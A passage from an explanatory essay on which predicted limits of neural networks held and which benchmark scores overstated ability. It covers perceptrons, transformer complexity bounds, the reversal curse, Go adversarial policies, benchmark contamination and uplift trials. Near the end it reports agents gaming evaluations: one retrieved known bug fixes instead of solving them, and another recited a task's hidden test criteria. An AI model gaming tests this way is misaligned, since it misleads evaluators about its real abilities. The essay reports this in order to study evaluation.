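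So we can't tell from this record how often such predictions fail. The bias matters less for judging whether a particular claim was right. GPT-3 could add three and five, which refutes a claim about "any pure LM" regardless of how many other claims were right.

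## Limits derived from architecture and training, and which of them held

Some claims about what networks can't do are theorems, or at least derivations precise enough to test. They deserve more trust than the failed predictions about sums, tables and long answers, none of which followed from a theorem about the systems they were meant to cover. But people can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct proof, as the oldest well-known example shows.

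### Minsky and Papert's perceptrons

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed a simple kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. A perceptron, as they defined it, first works out many yes-or-no features $\varphi$ of a picture $X$, each independently of the others. It then adds the features up using weights, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold:

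$$\psi(X) = 1 \iff \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\, \varphi(X) > \theta$$

Training a perceptron adjusts the weights $\alpha_\varphi$ and the threshold $\theta$, but not the features. A feature that depended on the whole picture could compute the answer by itself, so Minsky and Papert limited each feature to a small patch or a few points.

Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can determine whether a figure is connected (all in one piece) if each of its features covers only a small patch. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is disconnected. Changing only its left end or only its right end gives the second and third figures, which are connected. Changing both ends gives the fourth, which is disconnected. To classify the first three correctly, the perceptron's total must be at or below the threshold for the first figure and rise above it when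 either end changes. No feature covers both ends, so when both change, the two increases add up and the total is even further above the threshold. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

The same reasoning applies to "exclusive or", which requires answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each feature depends on only one input, turning on either input must push the total over the threshold, but turning on both then pushes it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes. Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd) only if at least one feature depends on every point.

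These theorems are still true, but what Minsky and Papert wrote about networks with more layers was a conjecture. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, traces their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" to 1969 and calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In a 1971 report to funders, Minsky and Papert wrote that virtually nothing was known about what layered machines could compute, but that they believed such machines could compute little more than simple perceptrons could.

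Researchers already knew that a large enough layered network could compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs, but they had no good way to train one until the 1980s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) describes a small layered network that learned exclusive or after 2,232 training repetitions. He wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. This one success refuted the idea that such networks couldn't learn the task, but it did little to predict whether they would ever learn anything difficult. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce error, would fail to scale up, but developers use this method to train today's language models.

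*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that the results contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research. Papert complained that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". More than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons *could* do. But he admitted that it had misleadingly suggested that the simple networks were the heart of the approach. Even after years of working on perceptrons, he and Minsky sometimes needed years more to prove one of their intuitions or discover that it was wrong.

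### Parity and attention

Minsky and Papert chose perceptrons as the simplest machines that were clearly parallel, with no loops or feedback. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, also works in parallel when it computes a single token. It has a fixed number of layers, and the attention heads in each layer process every position in the text at once. It can't go through the input one symbol at a time and keep a running count, as a person would.

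Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, turned this intuition into theorems about parity and matching brackets. The stronger results concern *hard attention*, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can capture the heads' attention, so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols, where $c$ does not depend on the input's length. But changing any bit changes the parity, so the network does no better than chance on long enough inputs.

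Practical transformers use *soft attention*, which takes a weighted average over all positions. For these transformers, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one symbol out of $n$ shifts the final activation by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. As strings get longer, the probabilities that the network gives to "odd" and "even" therefore become almost equal.

A network can give two answers almost equal probabilities and still favour the right one. If it always gave the correct answer a probability of 50.1%, it would have a high prediction error, but picking the likelier answer would always be right. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. Adding layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is standard in practical transformers, let them make it as confident as they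 liked. The claim that transformers can't compute parity therefore holds for hard attention but not for the soft attention used in practice.

For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that is perfect on all shorter inputs, and Hahn wrote that the results need not be conclusive evidence of practical limits. Hahn also thought the practical success of transformers despite their theoretical limits suggested that models too weak for the formal languages of linguistic theory can still approximate natural language well.

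Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In 2024 Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that a transformer can compute parity on long inputs only if its weights are so finely tuned that small changes ruin the result, and training tends to settle on weights that are less sensitive. Because the solution is hard to learn, an evaluator should still expect a transformer that answers in one pass to have trouble with parity on long strings. A different method of training might make the solution easier to learn.

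### The TC⁰ bound

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, and this limit covers soft attention too. The proof assumes only that the numbers inside the network have a precision of about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. This is realistic because $\log_2 n$ is only 11 for GPT-3's maximum input of 2,048 tokens, and such models use 16- or 32-bit numbers.

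A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Each gate checks whether at least, or at most, $k$ of its inputs are 1.

Parity is in TC⁰. One layer of gates checks, for every $k$, whether at least $k$ bits are 1 and whether at most $k$ are. A second layer combines each pair of checks to find out whether exactly $k$ bits are 1. A third answers "odd" if this holds for any odd $k$:

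$$\text{odd}(x) = \bigvee_{k \text{ odd}} \Big( \big[\textstyle\sum_i x_i \ge k\big] \wedge \big[\sum_i x_i \le k\big] \Big)$$

Three layers of threshold gates are enough to compute parity for inputs of any length, so Merrill and Sabharwal's bound can't explain why parity is difficult for transformers. Hahn's hard-attention networks belong to a smaller class, AC⁰, whose gates can't count and whose circuits can't compute parity.

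Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a one-pass transformer should be unable to solve, including systems of linear equations and planning in general. These conclusions assume that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other complexity classes, as complexity theorists expect. More precision doesn't seem to remove the limits, since *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) places transformers in TC⁰ even at precision far beyond what is practical.

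Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest using behaviour to test such assumptions, by training a transformer on a problem thought to lie outside TC⁰. If the network generalised perfectly to harder cases than it had trained on, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC⁰ after all.

### Five shuffled cups

Theorists believe that tracking a ball under shuffled cups is a problem outside TC⁰. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under A. Someone repeatedly swaps two of the cups, and the player has to work out where the ball ends up.

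| Positions swapped | Cups from left to right |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

The ball is now in position 5. To find parity, you only need to count the ones, but here the order of the swaps matters. The first two swaps put the ball in position 3, but in the opposite order they would have put it in position 2.

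With four cups, the problem is in TC⁰ because rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler steps that counting gates can handle. Rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way, and in the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no one-pass transformer can play the game correctly with five cups for every number of swaps.

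That still allows many swaps. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one rearrangement remained. This would take 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. If each round needed one layer, 60 layers could handle $2^{60}$ swaps, about a billion billion, which is more than any context window could hold. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small ones. So the theorem doesn't explain why a one-pass model fails after twenty swaps, and the model has probably not learned a good method.

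A player can avoid the difficulty by writing down the row after every swap, as in the table. Each new row depends only on the row above it and the next swap, however long the game has lasted. A language model can do the same in a chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves this in general. A network with a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits of precision can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it answers directly. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, roughly because each step can record the result of one more gate. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy at combining rearrangements like those in the game, especially for networks with few layers.

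According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it adds much more on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to that length. For 1,000 swaps, logarithmic growth gives about ten steps and proportional growth gives about a thousand.

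Merrill and Sabharwal had stated that their formal set-up excludes models that read their own earlier output. Their theorem still holds, but it doesn't show that a chatbot that writes out its reasoning can't plan or solve equations, as some used it to predict. Kambhampati's argument about planning had the same gap, because a fixed amount of computation per token limits the total only if the number of tokens is also fixed.

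As with parity, the theorem about chain of thought shows only that suitable weights exist. The model must also have room to write all the steps, a condition that became important in the dispute over Apple's 2025 puzzle study.

### Answering without written reasoning

One-pass limits still matter to anyone who relies on reading a model's chain of thought, because they affect how much the model can work out without writing anything down. The theorems don't quantify this, so researchers have measured it.

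In December 2025 a Redwood Research post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, described a test in which models had to answer fairly easy mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a selective American school competition three and a half minutes. This time had been doubling about every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the three and a half minutes is rough, though a constant bias in the estimates would not affect the doubling time. METR estimated almost five hours for the same model when it could reason and use tools. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large.

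A follow-up in January 2026 tested whether models could combine facts they already knew, again without writing anything before answering. A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combined two facts, compared with about 10% for GPT-4, and 34% of those that combined three. On questions that combined four facts, every model was at or near chance.

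The steep decline fits the idea that each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one before, so a model eventually runs out of layers. It could also occur because each extra fact adds another chance of error. Either way, nobody could have derived these figures from the TC⁰ bound, which applied equally to GPT-4 and to models that scored several times as high. An evaluator who needs to know what a new model can do without writing out its reasoning has to test it.

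### Letters hidden inside tokens

Some more modest derivations have held up better. In 2020 Gwern attributed GPT-3's poor rhyming and spelling to tokenization. A model has no direct access to the letters in a token, so it can learn the spelling only indirectly, for instance from texts that spell words out. It should therefore make mistakes about letters even when it can answer much harder questions about meaning. As predicted, many models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception rather than of thought.

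In 2024, Fu and colleagues tested a range of models on a large number of words and found that tokens only partly explained errors in counting letters. The models could usually recognise which letters a word contained, but miscounted them. Errors had little to do with how common the word or its tokens were, and were most closely related to how many letters occurred more than once. Most models couldn't correctly count letters that appeared more than twice. The prediction that models would miscount letters was therefore correct, but counting in one pass seems to have been at least as much of a problem as identifying the letters.

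Both explanations suggest having the model spell the word out first. If it writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter usually becomes its own token, and the model can number the r's as it goes. Reasoning models can do this unprompted, and a model with a code tool can count the letters with a program. The weakness now mainly affects models that answer immediately. The "strawberry" question has also become so famous that a correct answer to it is almost no evidence that a model can count letters.

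### Ciphers with unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues tried to predict a language model's mistakes from its training objective, which is to predict text. They asked which versions of a task would be harder for such a model, whereas Bender and Koller had asked whether it could do the task at all. McCoy and colleagues expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, and worse when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even if the input fully determined that answer.

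In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did much better with a shift of thirteen places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with shifts that people rarely use.

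Bayes' rule explains why the probability of the answer could matter:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. A model that decodes imperfectly is left with several candidates. Suppose the letters favour the correct sentence over a near miss by 20 to 1, but the near miss is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. This predicts the direction of the mistakes as well as their frequency, since a model should tend to turn strange sentences into more ordinary ones.

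McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much better than earlier models, above all on rare versions of common tasks. But on the cipher task its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable. The effect therefore remained after the move to reasoning models, which overturned several bolder predictions. These percentages are now out of date, because later models are stronger than o1 and a model that can run code can decode any shift with a few lines. An evaluator should still include some improbable messages in a decoding test, because a test of only ordinary English could overstate how well a model follows the rule.

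### A route that next-token training fails to find

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish how a model writes from how it trains, which critics often confuse. A model writes by reading its own earlier tokens, so its errors might compound. In training, it learns to predict each token from the *correct* earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing. If compounding were the only problem, the model might still have learned to predict each token almost perfectly, and a program that checked its work and backtracked might be enough to get a good plan from it. But Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that for some tasks, teacher forcing never produces an accurate predictor.

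Their task uses a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring points, and the name of the point at the end of one arm. It has to list the points on the path from the centre to that end point. Only the first step involves a choice, because each arm has no further branches.

During training, the model sees the correct first step before it has to predict the second. It can therefore get every later point right by looking up what comes after the previous one, without considering the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that read its questioner's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about finding the way from predicting the later points. It has to learn the first step from the first token alone, which is too hard because it requires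 tracing a whole arm without guidance about the points in between.

If this is right, a trained model should guess the first step and then follow that arm perfectly to the end. With $d$ arms, it would find the destination about $1/d$ of the time, or half the time with two arms. The experiments matched this prediction for both transformers and Mamba, a different network design. The models failed on new maps of the same kind they had trained on.

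The task is easy in reverse, since every point on an arm has only one neighbour closer to the centre. Models trained on the same routes written backwards learned them. Models that had to predict several tokens of the route at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones, could not use the shortcut, and in some settings they also learned the routes. These results are good evidence for the explanation, because each change removes the supposed cause and leaves the map unchanged.

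In 2025 Arvid Frydenlund showed that ordinary transformers of the kind used for language models can learn the task if the task or the supervision is changed. Frydenlund agreed that the shortcut used up the useful training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan's result is therefore about one way of training on one kind of data. A commercial model that can write notes could trace the route back from the destination before answering, and the result gives no reason to expect it to fail. The result is more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes a model on finished plans and hopes it will learn to make them.

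### Facts learned in one direction

Next-token training on "A is B" directly rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. A person who learns that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of the Federal Republic of Germany can usually answer "Who was the ninth chancellor?", but a model might not be able to.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that a fictitious person had composed a fictitious piece of music. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the correct name for 96.7% of questions that supplied the description. When they put the name first, it gave the correct description for 50% of questions that supplied the name. Accuracy fell to 0.1% or less in both cases when the question reversed the training order. The model gave the correct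 name no higher probability than a random one, so the low accuracy was not due to the model having the answer but failing to output it.

A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the web contains far more text that starts from Tom Cruise than from his mother. That imbalance can't explain the first experiment's results, because the facts in it were invented.

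Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic had found a related effect a month earlier using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular piece of text had more weight in training. In models of up to 52 billion parameters, text that mentioned two phrases in the same order as the test sentence could have a strong influence, but the influence dropped to almost nothing when the phrases were in the opposite order.

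The reversal curse affects facts that a model has stored in its weights. If "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually answer the reversed question. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, in which they kept names and other chosen phrases intact. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues got better generalisation from fine-tuning by adding to the training data inferences that a model had drawn from facts in its prompt. A deployed model asked to name a woman's famous child can also search the web, or list likely celebrities and check who their mothers are. The weakness is most likely to reappear when a company fine-tunes a model on documents that state each fact in only one order.

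### Predicting a contrast

Each of these four derivations specifies a task that anyone can set, such as counting letters or answering a reversed question, and a system, such as a model that reads tokens or one that has seen a fact in only one order. Each predicts the kind of error the model will make, such as drifting towards probable sentences, or choosing an arm at random and then following it correctly. Minsky and Papert's theorems also met these conditions, but their conjecture about layered networks specified neither a task nor a level of performance.

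The derivations also predict differences in performance within a single model. A better model was enough to refute Bender and Koller's claim about three plus five. McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, which can remain true while both scores rise. Such a comparison is also better evidence about the mechanism, because a weak model might fail on ciphers for many reasons, but few of them would make its success depend on how likely the hidden message is.

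Not all of these were strictly predictions. McCoy and colleagues, and Bachmann and Nagarajan, each predicted a particular failure from the training objective and then tested for it. The full explanation of letter-counting errors came after people had noticed them, and the explanation of the reversal curse developed alongside the experiments. An explanation fitted to a known failure deserves less credit than one that predicts a new failure, although it can gain credit by identifying a remedy that works.

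If a derivation specifies which system it covers, evaluators can tell when it stops applying. For example, if a product splits words into letters before counting the letters, evaluators should no longer expect the "strawberry" mistake, even though the underlying model still reads tokens.

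## High test scores that overstated ability

Test scores have also misled people, usually because a system succeeded under particular conditions and its examiners concluded that it had a broader ability. How each mistake was discovered matters to an evaluator. If a better test revealed it, the fault was in the original test, and there is reason to distrust behavioural evidence in general only if the mistake could not have been found without understanding the system's workings.

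### What Hans could really do

Clever Hans, the horse that tapped out answers to sums, belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin. By 1904 von Osten was giving visitors demonstrations in which Hans also seemed to handle fractions and give the date. A commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager looked for tricks and found none. Von Osten wasn't cheating, but many people took the commission's report as evidence that the horse could calculate.

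The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time. In some trials, the questioner held up a number card without looking at it. In others, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner.

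Pfungst next watched the people instead of the horse. They leaned forward slightly when Hans began to tap, and their heads rose a little when he reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose, without asking a question. He later played the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping while people thought of numbers, and saw the same small movement in nearly all of his 25 subjects.

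Pfungst corrected the result of the commission's behavioural test by running a better one. He didn't need to examine the horse's brain, even to work out how Hans got his answers. Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he had an unusual ability to respond to movements that a whole commission had missed.

### Sentences that share their words

The early language model BERT scored about 84% on the standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, so it seemed to have learned a good deal about what sentences mean. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that it was using a shortcut. A model can answer that the second sentence follows whenever all of its words also appear in the first, without considering how the words fit together.

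They had reason to suspect this, because the rule was right for 2,158 of the 2,419 training examples (89%) in which the first sentence contained all the words of the second.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote 30,000 new sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, but the second followed from the first in only half the pairs. For example, "the doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "the actor danced", and "if the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "the artist slept". BERT was right on nearly all the pairs where the second sentence followed, but on fewer than one in five of those where it didn't. Among pairs like the doctor example, where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, BERT was right on only about 4% of those where it didn't follow.

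When the researchers added similar examples to the training data, BERT learned to handle them, so nothing in its design had prevented it from telling the two kinds of pair apart. The original training data had rarely required it to make that distinction.

Knowledge of the training data suggested which sentences to try, but it couldn't have established how BERT would handle them. The 261 exceptions might have been enough to prevent BERT's mistakes, and only testing it on the new sentences showed that they weren't.

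McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen detected the shortcut by writing sentences on which it and the real ability give different answers. They did this without examining the model's internals and before anyone was harmed. Barez and colleagues nevertheless cite this study to argue that, unless we examine the internals, we can't tell a model that relies on a brittle shortcut from a sound one until something fails in use. Their argument is stronger when nobody has thought of the right test.

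### A Go program that loses to amateurs

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays the board game Go far above human level. It learned almost entirely by playing against itself. People naturally assumed that a program that could beat the best human players would easily beat weak ones, and for several years nobody thought of the right test for KataGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe training another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it was otherwise a weak player that human amateurs could beat. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of its own groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and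 a strong amateur player, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

The researchers found this weakness in KataGo by searching for it. More games against ordinary opponents would not have revealed it, because those opponents almost never play in the way that exposes it.

The search needed some access to the inside of KataGo, but only because the attacking program used a copy of the network to predict KataGo's replies. Nobody had to understand how the network chose its moves, and the researchers learned what the attack consisted of by looking at the games.

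Reasoning from the mechanism worked less well. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, and this might make it hard to track a long ring of stones. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a transformer, whose attention heads can connect distant points directly. They also tested a version of KataGo that Wu had trained on positions from the attack, and another that had gone through nine rounds of training against new attackers. Both KataGo versions resisted the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three programs in roughly 80% to 90% of games, so the convolutional design was not the main problem.

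KataGo can still beat people who play Go in the ordinary way, as its record suggested. It was wrong to infer from that record that it couldn't lose to a much weaker player. This kind of mistake matters more for a program that guards something than for one that plays games, because an attacker will look for cases where it fails.

### Questions the model has already read

Contamination can inflate a score too. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that had been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

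Such a comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder. Zhang and colleagues tested people who had 15 minutes with each set and solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem from five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the text of the old questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. But the leading models did about as well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination had exaggerated an ability that these models did have.

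Test contamination can also produce high scores in models that lack the ability being tested. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on many copies scored very highly on the test. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, the scores fell to almost zero, about the same as those of models that had never read the test.

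How many copies does this take? A single copy reduced the models' prediction error on the test solutions, and by the researchers' extrapolation it took the error below what any amount of clean training could achieve. Barez and colleagues describe this as inflating "performance", which could give the wrong impression. The share of correct answers stayed close to the starting level with up to 10 copies and jumped at about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies came to

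$$\frac{100 \times 1.4 \text{ million}}{20 \times 344 \text{ million}} \approx 2\%$$

of all the text it trained on. A hundred copies would be a minute fraction of the trillions of tokens in a commercial model's training data, although larger models also memorise more easily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on new text diluted the effect.

Leaked questions seem to inflate scores more when they arrive late in training and make up a larger share of it. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% across six tests after fine-tuning on data that included three copies of each test. These copies made up more than a quarter of the data. A model fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data averaged 42.5%.

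Exact copies are the easiest kind of contamination to remove. Developers usually filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this misses reworded versions of the test problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded duplicates. They found at least one for every problem in a common programming test and for 76% of the problems in a harder one. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

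Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items were reworded duplicates of test questions. They then fine-tuned models on data containing the same proportion of reworded questions from MuSR, a test based on long stories such as murder mysteries. The models' scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the data. Setting aside some questions therefore doesn't protect a test, because a model can learn the style of the whole test from the rest.

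This also limits what Zhang and colleagues could detect. They designed their new arithmetic problems to be as similar as possible to the old ones, so a model that had learned to solve that type of problem, and little else, would do equally well on both. To find out whether a model can reason about quantities more generally, an evaluator needs questions of a different type. Spiesberger and colleagues tried this, and the gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests. The related test for the mysteries was a poor check, though, because it was so hard that the model was close to guessing.

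### Reciting the test

The evidence of leaks has become more direct. A base model keeps writing after it answers a question unless something stops it, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes what four public base models wrote next. After solving a problem from HumanEval, a programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test, in order, with the official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

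The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every question it had recited as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, the model with the highest average drops to last place. The adjusted scores shouldn't be read as estimates of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it can also recite, as Phi-2 probably could. The adjustment cuts ERNIE's score on the school arithmetic test from 91% to 17%, and its ability on fresh problems is very likely in between. The count also misses any question that a model has memorised in different words.

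Finished models that work as agents show similar signs. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and didn't specify how high or low each voice could go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the task's hidden tests would check. Textbooks give similar ranges, so the model could have guessed them. The paper also cites an earlier audit in which a Kimi K3.1 model kept applying a rule of this kind after the auditors had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as a guess. In a separate check, small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of that drop could be because the new versions were harder.

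An agent may not need to remember an answer that it can look up during the test. Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a programming tool. Many coding tests use real bugs that somebody has since fixed, and the fix is often in the project's history or on the web. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the cases it passed on a test called SWE-bench Pro. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked both sources. Looking up a known fix is useful at work, but it won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

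Researchers can also look for contamination without running the model, by searching its training data. This shows how the model was made, so it is closer to mechanistic evidence than to a test score. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that one public collection of training text contained 27.7% of the questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. But such a search can't show how much the leak raised the score. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of its benchmarks as possibly contaminated, yet leaving out the flagged questions made almost no difference to most results. To measure the inflation, researchers had to compare scores on clean and leaked questions, old and new ones, or original and reworded ones.

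### Virology tests and a real laboratory

A genuine test score can still overstate what people can do with a model. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Results like this raised concern that models could give beginners the practical skills to make a virus.

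Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with some safeguards switched off.

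The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

It would be easy to read too much into this result. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could miss a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. It would therefore have found no significant difference 64% of the time. If models made no difference at all, it would have found none about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% threshold. The likelihood ratio for a doubling of the odds, compared with no effect, is

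$$\frac{0.64}{0.95} \approx 0.67,$$

so an evaluator who had thought the two equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is about 0.28 and the probability falls to about 22%. The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

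Such high scores translated into so little help partly because the models lacked some abilities that the work needed. In the cloning task, which required analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, the models often got both wrong. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to order the correct ones. Tests that didn't require this kind of analysis could easily have missed this failure of the models.

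The rest of the explanation has more to do with the participants. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching. A model could have all the knowledge its test score suggested and still be unable to pass it on to someone new to lab work.

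A better teaching method or a more experienced user could help only if the models already had the knowledge. The trial's results don't fully establish whether they did, and Hong and colleagues point out that the trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve. They also warn against treating it as a worst case, because the models date from mid-2025 and participants had no specialised biology tools.

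### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR ran a similar test of AI help with programming. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix more than 60% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

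The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. A controlled measurement found that they took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the benchmark had also suggested that AI would help.

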